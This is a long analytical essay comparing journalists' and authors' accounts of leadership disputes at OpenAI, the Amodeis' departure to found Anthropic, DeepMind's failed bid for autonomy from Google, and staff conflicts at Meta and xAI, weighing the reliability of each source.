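Hao's thesis in *Empire of AI* is that AI companies resemble the European colonial empires, which seized resources, exploited labour and justified both with a story about progress. She calls empire the only metaphor that fits, in a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Empire of AI Quotes*. She says the companies seize data, land, water and minerals, and exploit people who label data and filter disturbing text for very low pay. In an interview with Long Lead, she asked how anyone could justify million-dollar packages for AI researchers while these workers earn a couple of dollars an hour.

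Hao accepts that OpenAI's founders may have been sincerely afraid of what powerful AI could do. According to Big Think, she also thinks the company's mission has worked as marketing, because it motivates staff, attracts investors and quiets public alarm. Both can be true, but a reader who agrees with Hao will find it hard to believe that arguments about safety are only about safety.

Hagey is interested in why Altman keeps having the same fight. Her first example is Loopt, the location-sharing company he founded as a student. Senior managers there complained to the board that he sometimes said things that weren't true, and a dozen of its leaders asked for him to be replaced. At Y Combinator, the start-up investor he later ran, co-founder Jessica Livingston was hurt to learn how much of his time was going to OpenAI. Hagey also finds a precedent at Loopt for OpenAI's approach to regulation.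 Altman talked openly about the privacy dangers of tracking people's phones, used those fears to present his company as the careful one, and offered to help lawmakers write the rules.

If Hagey is right, the disputes at OpenAI had less to do with AI than most participants believe. People at Loopt, Altman's earlier location-sharing start-up, made much the same complaint about him. The parallel has limits, since start-ups often have angry managers and Hagey already knew how the OpenAI disputes had turned out when she researched Loopt. Still, the Loopt complaints are hard to explain as a clash between safety and speed, because none of the people who made them thought the product could cause a catastrophe.

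### Clans, tribes, doomers and boomers

Two days after Altman's removal, Hao and her Atlantic colleague Charlie Warzel published *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, one of the first detailed accounts of the company's factions. They interviewed ten current and former employees and reported that Altman had called the groups inside the company "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff. The email predates GPT-3, ChatGPT and the departure of Amodei's group, so journalists didn't invent the divisions to explain the boardroom crisis. But one word from an email is weak evidence of how deep the divisions went, and Altman may have used it because he wanted people to stop behaving like tribes.

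Hao described two factions to Hendrix that same week. Some people had joined OpenAI to build and sell products, and others because they believed the nonprofit could halt development if it had to. ChatGPT then gave both groups evidence that they were right. The first could point to its hundred million users, and the second to the unplanned and sometimes abusive ways people used it. Hao placed Altman and Brockman with the builders and Sutskever with those who were afraid, and presented Altman's removal as the point at which this tension reached the board.

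Hao also cautioned that nobody outside knew why the directors had acted. By the time she finished her book, she had interviewed about nine times as many OpenAI people, and her emphasis had changed. Her "bottom line" on Altman's removal, as Hashim quotes it, is that he had manipulated and lied to people for years, sometimes with Brockman's help. She still describes the factions, but as the setting for the dispute rather than its cause. Her move away from her own first explanation, after much more work, is better evidence against it than a rival's criticism would be.

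In *Gods and Demons* (2025), the tenth chapter of *Empire of AI*, Hao uses two sets of names for the groups. "Safety" and "Applied" are parts of OpenAI. Safety staff studied and tried to limit the dangers of the models, and Applied staff turned the models into products. "Doomers" and "Boomers" are movements that extend well beyond the company. Doomers think AI could kill most or all of humanity, and the most extreme want to slow or stop its development. Boomers think it is a moral duty to develop AI as fast as possible. Hao links them to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began largely as a joke at the expense of effective altruists.

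These labels don't line up very well. An engineer in Applied might want to ship a product on time and have no opinion about the fate of civilisation. According to The Nation, Hao describes two company retreats at which Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing a deceitful superintelligence, and he was the chief scientist, not a member of a safety team. Hao places Amodei awkwardly between the camps, as someone who wanted to speed up the development of AI while holding back its adoption. Other writers in 2023 used "doomers" for the companies that were already ahead and wanted to keep their models proprietary, a definition that would include OpenAI as a whole.

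Hao reports that people could not tell which faction Altman belonged to. Before the release of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, she writes, he privately told Safety staff that he shared their view and that the company should invest more in their research, and privately told Applied staff to keep going. Altman's defenders would say that a chief executive has to keep both groups working, and some of Hao's interviewees did think he had a hard job mediating between them. But if each group thought he was on its side, learning that he had told the other something different would turn a disagreement about safety into a grievance about his honesty. Something like this seems to have happened more than once.

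Hao also thinks the two camps agree on what matters most, that AGI is more or less inevitable and that people like themselves should control it. Unlike most writers on OpenAI, she therefore favours neither camp. She can also pass quickly over whether the doomers' fears are correct, which is the question the factions themselves cared about.

### Effective altruism in the two books

Hao is hostile to effective altruism. She calls it the perfect ideology for Silicon Valley because it lets people pursue wealth and think about the far future while ignoring the homeless people outside their offices. To show how its members reason, she goes through a 2013 paper in which the philosopher William MacAskill compared working for a charity with getting rich and donating. He assumed that the donor could pay for two charity workers, that each would work at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one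 the donor would otherwise have joined, and that half the good the donor would have done there would have happened anyway. These assumptions give donating a forty-to-one advantage (two times ten, doubled because of the last assumption). Hao calls the numbers arbitrary, and modest changes to them would produce a very different answer.

Her account of how the movement reached the labs is more useful than her opinion of it. She writes that many members of OpenAI's Safety clan were early adherents, and that online forums encouraged members to take jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind to steer them from inside. Funding for this kind of safety research grew at the same time. Citing estimates compiled by a member of the movement and data published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, she reports that it passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, more than double the average of the previous seven years.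 She thinks this helped fill both Anthropic and OpenAI's safety teams.

But Hao gives much better evidence that the movement supplied people than that anybody directed them once they arrived. A person who takes a job because a forum recommended it may still do what the employer says. Her account also becomes harder to test after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, bringing down its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor. Hao writes that many people then dropped the label, while the movement's networks, values and vocabulary survived. This is plausible, since people who stop calling themselves effective altruists don't change their views overnight. But it also means that a person who denies any connection can still count as evidence of the movement's influence.

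Hagey's reconstruction of Altman's removal gives effective altruism a much smaller role. One rumour in 2023 was that effective altruists on the board had plotted against him. If the first complaints came from his chief technology officer and chief scientist, and concerned his management and honesty, the directors with links to the movement were responding to executives who had worked with him for years. Their beliefs may still have affected how seriously they took the complaints. A director who thinks AGI could destroy humanity has more reason to worry about a chief executive's honesty than one who doesn't. According to an Atlantic article by Hao, cited in Fortune (2025), Sutskever made that connection himself when he said that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

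### Why Amodei and his colleagues left

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela was vice-president of safety and policy. At the end of 2020 they left with nearly a dozen colleagues and founded Anthropic. Hao writes that people called the split "The Divorce". The group is the best example of a real faction at OpenAI, because its members acted together and made some sacrifice to do so.

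In a short, friendly announcement in December 2020, OpenAI wrote that Amodei and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. Companies write such notices to avoid a quarrel, so it deserves little weight as an explanation of the split. Its forecast was also badly wrong, since much of Anthropic's business now consists of selling its Claude models.

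Anthropic's founders have usually said they left OpenAI over safety. Amodei was more specific in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He denied that they had left because of the Microsoft deal or had objected to commercialisation as such, pointing out that he had helped build GPT-3 and bring it to market. He was concerned with how a company did these things and whether its leaders were trustworthy and sincere. He thought it more productive to leave with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

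Hao agrees with the founders that safety was a cause of the split, but gives Altman a much larger part in it. In *Gods and Demons* she writes that Amodei's group took the possibility of catastrophe far more seriously than Altman did, and that this changed how they judged his behaviour. One of their grievances was that what Altman had promised Microsoft differed from what he had told them. She also writes that in 2020 he let people who disagreed about the deal and about the release of GPT-3 believe they still had a say when he had already decided. On her account, Amodei saw this as immoral conduct by a man who might end up in charge of the most dangerous technology ever built.

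Hao's version is compatible with Amodei's denial that he left over the Microsoft deal, because she writes that he objected to what Altman had concealed about it. Amodei's private notes also fit this account. According to Tech Brew and a New Yorker passage quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, the notes put a charter promise to stop competing with a safer rival at the top of his demands during the Microsoft negotiations. Accounts that attribute the split to Microsoft and accounts that attribute it to safety may therefore describe the same dispute.

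Hagey published her fullest account of the split in The Wall Street Journal in 2026. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* calls it the most complete so far and notes that she interviewed current and former employees of both companies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Hagey found plenty of support for the explanation that the split was over safety. She also found years of resentment over status and credit, much of it centred on Brockman rather than Altman.

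The dispute began soon after Amodei joined in 2016, when OpenAI's leaders discussed whether they might one day sell AGI to governments, including the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. The Decoder reports that Amodei found the idea completely unacceptable and Brockman did not. eWeek describes it as a fundraising plan that Brockman floated. Both outlets are summarizing the same article, but they disagree about whether this was a hypothetical discussion or a plan.

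Later they fought over the language models. Dario Amodei had led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and didn't want Brockman involved. Daniela Amodei, who was helping to lead the project, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join it, according to SmarterX, a training company that summarised the article. Dario Amodei also felt that OpenAI's leaders kept passing him over, for example when they left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. He wrote a memo arguing that the ideal AI company would be 75% public good and 25% market, which suggests he wasn't opposed to all commercial activity.

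The New York Times had reported another version in November 2023, in an article on the feuding OpenAI board by Metz and two colleagues. Willison (2023) quotes its claim, from three people, that Amodei's group first asked the board to push Altman out and left only when that failed. Hagey's article includes something close to the reverse: SmarterX reports that by 2020 Altman had accused the Amodeis of plotting against him to the board. If the group did go to the directors, OpenAI's board faced a revolt over Altman's leadership three years before it removed him, and the people who complained in 2023 were repeating an earlier attempt. If it didn't, the three sources may have been passing on an accusation that people inside the company had come to treat as fact. The Times article also dates the departure to 2021, when most accounts put it at the end of 2020. This small error suggests that the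 reporters treated the episode as background and didn't check it closely.

| Version | Safety | Commercial deals | Credit and control | Trust in leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao | Central | Altman misled staff about Microsoft | Not prominent | Central, and mainly about Altman |
| Hagey's 2026 article | Well supported | A dispute over selling AGI to governments | Central, and mainly about Brockman | Important |
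| The New York Times, 2023 | Not the focus | Not the focus | Not the focus | Central: the group tried to remove Altman |
| Amodei in 2024 | Central | Denied as the reason | Not mentioned | Important |
| OpenAI in 2020 | Not mentioned | Research preferred to products | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Distrust of OpenAI's leaders is the most widely supported explanation for the split. Hao, Hagey, the Times and Amodei all include it, and only a diplomatic company announcement leaves it out. Safety has nearly as much support, but it is less useful for distinguishing between the explanations, because Altman would also have said that he cared about safety, and the disagreement was over what that required of him. Opposition to commerce itself looks like the weakest explanation, because Amodei denies it and his denial fits what he and his colleagues did before and after they left.

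It is harder to judge whether resentment over credit contributed to the split. The silence of Anthropic's founders on this point is very weak evidence, because people rarely volunteer that they left a job over something like not being invited to meet a former president. But a former colleague who wanted to make a principled resignation look petty would choose exactly this kind of detail. The grievances may also have been combined. If Brockman took over a project that Amodei had built, Amodei would lose status and, in his own view, the world would lose a careful person in charge of a dangerous technology. He may not have known which bothered him more. The dozen people who left did not necessarily share the same reason, and all these accounts are mostly about Amodei.

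The rivalry since then has also given everyone reasons to remember the split in a particular way. Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* reports that Amodei, speaking to colleagues in recent months, compared the legal battle between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. She calls this a brand strategy, known inside Anthropic as the "healthy alternative". After OpenAI took a Pentagon contract that Anthropic had walked away from, Amodei wrote that the events fitted a pattern he had often seen from Altman, according to The Decoder. These remarks are good evidence of what Amodei thinks of Altman now, but weaker evidence of what he thought in 2020, before the two men ran competing companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

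### Criticism of Hao's selection of facts, and her corrections

Hao's critics mostly accept her reporting on OpenAI but attack the arguments she makes alongside it. Hashim calls the reporting exemplary but thinks that polemic often undermines it. He objects that she dismisses AGI because nobody can define intelligence, even though OpenAI defines AGI by the work it could do. He also objects that she dismisses catastrophic risk as speculation. He finds her economics one-sided, since technology has raised life expectancy and living standards over the long run. He also notes that she likes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but says almost nothing about the harm they can do.

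Hashim isn't neutral, since he once ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Hao treats the effective altruism movement harshly. His objections still seem mostly fair. A writer who has already decided that talk of catastrophe serves the companies' interests has less reason to ask whether a particular safety researcher was right about a particular model, so her book is less useful on that question. Hao would probably answer that the critics wanted a different book. She writes in her author's note, quoted in SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, that hers is "not a corporate book" and that OpenAI is a prism through which to see something larger.

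The most serious factual error came from that larger story. In her chapter on the environment, Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, part of Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's population of about 88,000. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, challenged the figure in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*. Hao replied with material that he thought confirmed his criticism. She acknowledged the error on social media in November 2025, according to WIRED (2025), and thanked him for raising it.

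The following month, Hao (2025) explained that a Chilean government document had given the residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger. In the corrected text, the data centre could use about 4.5% more water than the whole population, since Google's 169 litres a second comes to 5.33 billion litres a year and the residents used 5.10 billion in 2019. The original figure implied that each resident used about a sixth of a litre of water a day, which should have looked wrong. Hao accepted that a sense-check would have caught the error and took full responsibility.

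Masley thinks even the corrected comparison is misleading, because 169 litres a second is the most Google could draw, not what it would normally use. He estimates that the data centre would use about 22% as much water as the residents. Hao kept the maximum, arguing that scientists haven't agreed on how much to reduce it for a data centre that doesn't exist yet, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it requested a 48% increase for three sites. "Could use" is accurate for a maximum, but most readers will take it as a prediction of what the data centre would use.

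Her other correction concerned her statement that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water worldwide by 2027. The researchers she relied on had estimated withdrawal, which includes water that a power station or data centre takes in and later returns, and not all of that water was fresh.

Both errors made the companies look worse, as one would expect if her thesis had made her less careful. Neither involves OpenAI's factions, the removal or the split, and her readiness to publish the arithmetic and credit a hostile reader counts in her favour. But Masley could find the mistake because the numbers came from public documents. Nobody who wasn't present can check what Altman told Safety staff in private, so the lack of corrections to those chapters is only mildly reassuring.

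## Accounts of disputes at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

If OpenAI's troubles came from a general conflict between safety and commerce, other frontier labs should have had similar disputes. Google DeepMind is the best comparison, because its founders were trying to keep AGI out of a large company's control before OpenAI existed. Meta and xAI show how disputes end when staff have no realistic way to remove the person in charge.

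Two writers have told most of the DeepMind story. Parmy Olson broke the story in The Wall Street Journal in 2021 and returned to it in *Supremacy* (2024), a parallel account of Hassabis and Altman. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, published *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, in 2026.

### The ethics board Google promised

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when a scientist who talked about AGI risked being laughed at. Within a few years, Google, Facebook and Microsoft were offering DeepMind's researchers two or three times what it could pay. Hassabis concluded that he would have to take money from a large technology company or sell to one.

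Facebook offered $800 million for DeepMind, according to Olson's interview with Keen On America. The founders wanted an ethics board, with some independent members, that would legally control any AGI they built. Mark Zuckerberg refused. Google offered $650 million and accepted the board, and DeepMind sold to Google in 2014. If Olson's figures are right, the founders gave up $150 million partly to get the board, which is better evidence that they were serious about it than anything they said afterwards. But Google also appealed to them because its co-founder, Larry Page, shared Hassabis's belief in AGI and was happy to leave him alone.

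Accounts differ on what became of the board. Olson told Keen On America that it "never actually happened". But Futurism, summarising an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, said that an ethics board existed and that Hassabis and his original team, rather than Google, controlled it. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board had met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in 2015. These accounts could all be true if the founders had a written agreement and one meeting, but never a working board.

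The disagreement over who controlled the board matters more, because a board run by the founders would only have moved control of AGI from one set of executives to another, whereas independent members would have restrained the founders as well as Google. DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell which kind it was.

### The attempt to leave

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, which let some of its projects become separate businesses. Olson told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that Google said DeepMind's founders could do the same, and that they spent years with lawyers designing a new kind of company. They called it a "global interest corporation", which Olson compared to a United Nations body or a charity. Former politicians and other prominent people would sit on its board. The founders approached Barack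 Obama and Al Gore, and some of the people they asked agreed to serve, though Olson doesn't say which.

The founders flew the entire staff to Scotland to announce the plan. According to Olson's reporting for the book, Google had by then signed a term sheet agreeing to give the new organisation $15 billion over ten years. A term sheet sets out a deal's main points and usually doesn't bind either side to complete it. The sum averages $1.5 billion a year, which was generous for a research laboratory at the time but would not keep a frontier lab going today.

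In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Hassabis had told DeepMind staff on a video call the previous month that negotiations with Google for more autonomy had ended without a deal. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The founders had first asked for outsiders to oversee Google's use of AGI. Their later requests included a legal structure that nonprofits use and, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), a partial spin-out.

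The Journal attributed its account to "people familiar with the matter", and its agreement with *Supremacy* is little corroboration, because Olson wrote both. The outline is still hard to doubt, because Hassabis told hundreds of people that the talks had ended, and a company-wide trip to Scotland would be difficult to invent. The evidence for the term sheet is weaker, because far fewer people would have seen it. Olson also told Keen On America that she did not know which Google executive had given Hassabis the news, and only assumed it was Sundar Pichai, the chief executive.

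Google's reasons for changing its mind are therefore largely guesswork. Olson points to Page's departure from management, which left Hassabis without his ally at the top. Google may also have decided that AI had become too valuable to give away. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*).

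The founders argued that no single company should control AGI. This is a safety argument of a sort, but it concerns who decides, and it leaves open how dangerous the technology is and how fast to build it. According to Olson, they wanted Google to fund another decade of trying to build AGI under a different board. That plan would have done little to reassure someone who thought the whole project too dangerous.

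Unlike OpenAI's directors, DeepMind's founders never had legal power over the people they were arguing with. They relied on a promise, a friendship with Page and, later, a document that Google could abandon, so Google could end the dispute by refusing.

### Olson's Hassabis and Mallaby's

Mallaby had far more of Hassabis's time than Olson did. The two men talked for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, and Mallaby also interviewed rivals, mentors and an estranged co-founder. Olson's interviewees included Legg and former DeepMind employees. Pan Macmillan's *Supremacy* page quotes the Financial Times on her "network of high-ranking sources".

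As with Hao and Hagey, each kind of access has a drawback. Olson's sources, who are former employees, may not have been in the meetings with Google. Hassabis was there, but he has an interest in how the meetings are portrayed. Mallaby's thirty hours with him will also produce stories that nobody else can check. At a London event with Mallaby, Hassabis told a story about his own ambition, saying he took the advice to do his best as an instruction to work to the point of near-death (Fortune (2026)).

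Appearing on stage with Hassabis doesn't make Mallaby dishonest, but he was helping to promote a book whose appeal depends on Hassabis being, as Mallaby put it that evening, "the most interesting figure in AI". The book calls Hassabis a remarkable human and a polymathic thinker, but it also includes criticism of him. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), a sceptical review, picks out Suleyman's complaint about how candid Hassabis was with his staff. The complaint resembles those about Altman, but Olson reported that DeepMind had removed Suleyman from management after a lawyer looked into allegations that he had bullied staff. Suleyman later apologised for having driven people too hard.

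Olson is harsher about the outcome, writing in *Supremacy* that Hassabis and Altman gave up on utopia and scientific discovery for prestige and money. In a summary of the book, *AI’s Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, she calls their ethics boards "a whitewash". Yet she told Keen On America and Hendrix that she saw no bad intent in either man. She thinks building AGI cost so much that anyone who tried would have ended up serving a technology giant.

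These positions are partly inconsistent, because a whitewash is deliberate, and founders who spent years trying and failing to get a real board weren't attempting one. Her remark about discovery is also less convincing now, since Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in October 2024 for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The prize does support another of her claims. She says Hassabis told his engineers that they would measure their success by winning two or three Nobels in ten years, and she thinks prestige drives him more than money or power does.

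Reviewers of Olson's book mostly criticized how she treated AI's potential and its ethics, which has little bearing on whether she described the negotiations with Google accurately. The Star's *A new book chronicles the battle over AI* (2024) found her "overly captivated" by what AI might do. When Keen made a similar criticism, that she had avoided the ethical questions, she replied that the last quarter of the book was nearly a polemic.

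It is hard to establish what Hassabis now thinks of his old plan. Olson quotes him as saying, when asked whether AGI still needed the ethics board he once wanted, that DeepMind had matured and could improve billions of lives, and that Google was a wonderful place. This avoids the question, as one might expect from someone who works there. Mallaby's portrait suggests that Hassabis also had a reason to want control of AGI whatever he thought of Google's motives, because he expected to play the decisive part in its arrival. In the book, he sees himself both as a pure scientist and as a kind of Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel on whom the outcome of an interstellar war depends. A review on the forum LessWrong calls the book a very good history but complains that Mallaby never says whether these ambitions conflict.

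Musk distrusted Hassabis for roughly that reason. According to Olson, Musk told OpenAI's engineers that Hassabis was an evil genius who wanted to dominate the world. Musk was not a disinterested judge, because he had invested in DeepMind and its founders had rejected his offer to buy it with Tesla stock.

### Other quarrels inside Google

A dispute at Google outside DeepMind looks more like a conflict between safety and commerce. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's research on AI ethics, helped write a paper warning that large language models could entrench stereotypes and spread misinformation. Both lost their jobs within months, in 2020 and 2021. Olson treats the dismissals as punishment for questioning the belief that bigger models are better. Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation after she set conditions for staying, but Gebru denied having resigned. Google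 said Mitchell had broken its rules by moving confidential files.

The researchers warned about biased and misleading systems, not the end of humanity, and Gebru has since been one of effective altruism's fiercest critics. So even when researchers clashed with a company over a model's dangers, they weren't the "safety side" that people describe at OpenAI.

Commercial interests could also favour caution. Before ChatGPT, Google had capable chatbots but did not release them. Olson says Google feared that a chatbot might say something toxic and embarrass the company, and that people might use a chatbot instead of its search engine, which brought in the advertising money. Noam Shazeer, who had helped build one of these chatbots, wanted to go faster. He left in frustration to start Character.ai and released his own. Suleyman and Hassabis also disagreed about which research would work. Suleyman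 saw the potential of language models years before ChatGPT, while Hassabis preferred to train AI on games.

Military contracts have caused the most visible protests among DeepMind's staff. When Google bought the company, the founders obtained a promise that their technology would not be used for military or surveillance purposes. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-signed the blog post explaining the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union, partly over this change and Google's work for the Israeli government. Google replied that it developed AI responsibly and encouraged open dialogue with employees. In February 2026 hundreds of Google employees and some OpenAI employees signed a letter backing Anthropic's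 refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

These employees objected to what a customer might do with a working system. Their objection doesn't depend on believing that AI might escape human control, and people who do believe that may be comfortable selling to an army. But the protests revive the founders' old question of whether Google can be trusted to decide alone, and this time a founder helped defend Google's decision.

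Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind in August 2026. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture" now that AGI was close. In a memo, Kavukcuoglu kept the mission of building AI responsibly and called for "absolute intention and velocity".

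There isn't much evidence that this change was a victory for speed over caution. Axios links it to employee pushback, several prominent departures and the delay of a model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which some unnamed company sources blamed partly on low morale. It doesn't say what the employees were objecting to. Well-placed sources are not much better than anyone else at predicting what will happen. In 2024, former executives told Olson that Hassabis might become Google's next chief executive.

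On the same day, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Google will invest in it and supply its computing power. Dean told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for similar freedom while inside Google. Dean may find it easier to get from outside, but Suleyman's public benefit corporation, Inflection, lost most of its staff to Microsoft soon after it was founded.

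### Meta: a quarrel among people who wanted to build

Yann LeCun founded Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 and for years ran it much like a university department, with long projects and open publication. In 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun now reported to Wang. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at FAIR, but spared the newly hired group building its next large models. Wang wrote to staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

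LeCun left at the end of the year to start a company. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that Wang learned fast but had no experience of research or of what attracts or repels researchers. He also said that the Llama 4 team had fudged its results a little by using different versions of the model for different tests, and that Zuckerberg had then lost confidence in everyone involved.

Part of this charge has support. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation in a popular public ranking of chatbots, and the ranking's operators complained that Meta had not made this clear enough. Meta's head of generative AI had denied a more serious accusation, that the company trained its models on the test questions, and LeCun's remark doesn't contradict that denial. LeCun's account of Zuckerberg's reaction is harder to check. LeCun was senior enough to have seen it, but he had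 not run the Llama 4 project, and he was raising money for a company built on the idea that language models will never reach human-level intelligence.

LeCun's dispute with Meta had little to do with safety. He thought the company had invested in the wrong technology and the wrong people. He was not asking it to slow down to protect the public, and he has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity. FAIR is closer to a faction than many groups called factions, because its members shared a view of research, but most of the public complaints came from LeCun rather than the group.

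### xAI: departures from a company one man controls

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven others, and by February 2026 at least half of the twelve had left. They gave different reasons. Igor Babuschkin, who left in August 2025, wrote warmly about Musk and said he would start an investment firm to support AI safety research, among other things. His statement shows that he cared about safety, but not that he left because xAI neglected it.

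The sharper criticism comes from unnamed sources. In February 2026, The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety a "dead org" at xAI, and another source who said that Musk wanted its chatbot, Grok, to be more unhinged because he equated safety with censorship. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at his companies and that he had no use for a powerless department set up to reassure outsiders. He attributed the latest departures to a reorganisation to make xAI work faster, which had meant parting with some people.

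In his answer, Musk disputes what a safety team is for but nearly concedes that xAI did not have much of one. The sources' claim about his motive is weaker, because former employees were interpreting what he wanted. Still, they could cite Grok's recent output. In the weeks before the article, users had been getting it to make sexualised pictures of real people, and regulators in several countries had opened inquiries.

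Two anonymous complaints are not enough to establish that xAI ever had a safety faction. The Verge's sources also thought the company was stuck trying to catch up with its rivals, but an engineer could make that complaint out of impatience as easily as out of concern about safety. In each of the departures, Musk decided the direction and the others could accept it or leave.

### How much of OpenAI's story is particular to OpenAI

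Of these disputes, the dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell were the most directly connected to the dangers of a model, though Google disputes the connection. DeepMind's founders wanted autonomy and gave concern about AGI as their reason. The dispute at Meta was over which research and products to back and who would run them. Personal control seems to have been the main issue at xAI, though safety was a real grievance for some of the people who left.

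Senior researchers left Meta and xAI in large numbers, with little sign that fear of catastrophe drove most of them out. This is evidence against treating every resignation from a frontier lab as a protest over safety. Some of the people who left OpenAI would probably have left even without safety concerns, because ambitious scientists have other offers and don't like being overruled. The explanation that blames effective altruist donors is even weaker outside OpenAI, and it is hard to see how it could help explain why LeCun fell out with Wang.

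Almost any workplace dispute is about control if described loosely enough, so finding such disputes at every company doesn't show that control explains everything. Beliefs about AGI also had an influence of their own. DeepMind's founders would have had little reason to approach a former president about joining their board if they had thought they were building a better search engine. Meta may have lacked a visible safety faction only because people who feared AGI didn't go to work for LeCun.

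OpenAI stands out because many of its employees held such beliefs and its board could act on them, or on its distrust of the chief executive, without an owner's approval. The different quarrels at other labs don't undermine Hagey's and Hao's explanations, which rely on Altman's character. But anyone who claims that safety and commerce must conflict wherever people build AGI needs to explain why the conflict was so much quieter at Google, where the founders had the same worry earlier.

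## Leaked documents and the investigations built on them

Hao asked her interviewees to repeat remembered quotations months apart because memories change. By contrast, a message that an executive posts to staff keeps its original wording and date however the dispute ends, and he can't easily deny having written it. It also shows what he was willing to tell people before he knew the outcome.

The person who leaks a document chooses which pages to hand over, and a reporter then chooses which sentences to print. Readers may therefore never see the reply or a friendlier message from the same week, or learn of the phone call that settled the matter. A genuine document can also be wrong, as Lightcap's memo about Altman's removal may have been.

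### The New Yorker on Altman

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* in The New Yorker in April 2026. They spent a year and a half on it, interviewed more than a hundred people and obtained over two hundred pages of Amodei's private notes, according to TuttoTech's *Il paradosso Altman, l'uomo che vuole costruire il futuro* (2026). They also had the memos that Sutskever compiled for the board before it dismissed Altman.

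Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the two reporters' description of these papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The argument depends on the accumulation, because most of the incidents, taken individually, could have an innocent explanation. But both men were recording grievances, so they were unlikely to note the times Altman told the truth. The length of Amodei's notes, two hundred pages, is therefore better evidence of how strongly he felt than of how often Altman misled him.

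Amodei's document is titled "My Experience at OpenAI", which suggests that he wrote at least some of it looking back. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* quotes his conclusion: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The episodes he describes are more useful than this conclusion because other people were present for some of them.

The most specific claim concerns OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft. Altman had agreed to Amodei's first demand, that OpenAI keep its charter promise to help a safer rival. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, which would have made the promise hard to keep. According to the passage Zvi quotes, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him and then made another colleague confirm that it was there. Altman told the reporters that he didn't remember this.

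A lawyer with the contract could check whether the provision existed. The evidence that Altman denied its existence comes from Amodei's notes and the colleague's memory. Someone may have added the provision late without Altman knowing, which would explain his first answer but not why he needed a second person to confirm a text he had just heard. His reply to the allegation also falls short of a denial. The episode makes the complaint about Microsoft in Hao's book much more concrete by identifying a clause that Altman allegedly misdescribed.

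The notes also bear on the dispute over whether the Amodeis tried to remove Altman in 2020. In one entry, Altman summons Dario and Daniela Amodei and tells them he has it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they have been plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei brings in the executive, who denies saying so. A person briefed on the exchange told the reporters that Altman then denied making the accusation. Altman says he accused the pair only of "political behavior".

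All sides therefore agree that Altman confronted the Amodeis about their conduct, so the accusation is unlikely to have been invented later. Their agreement doesn't establish whether it was true. Amodei had good reason to leave any approach to the board out of his own notes, and the detail that makes Altman look worst comes from someone who had been briefed on the conversation and so may not have been present.

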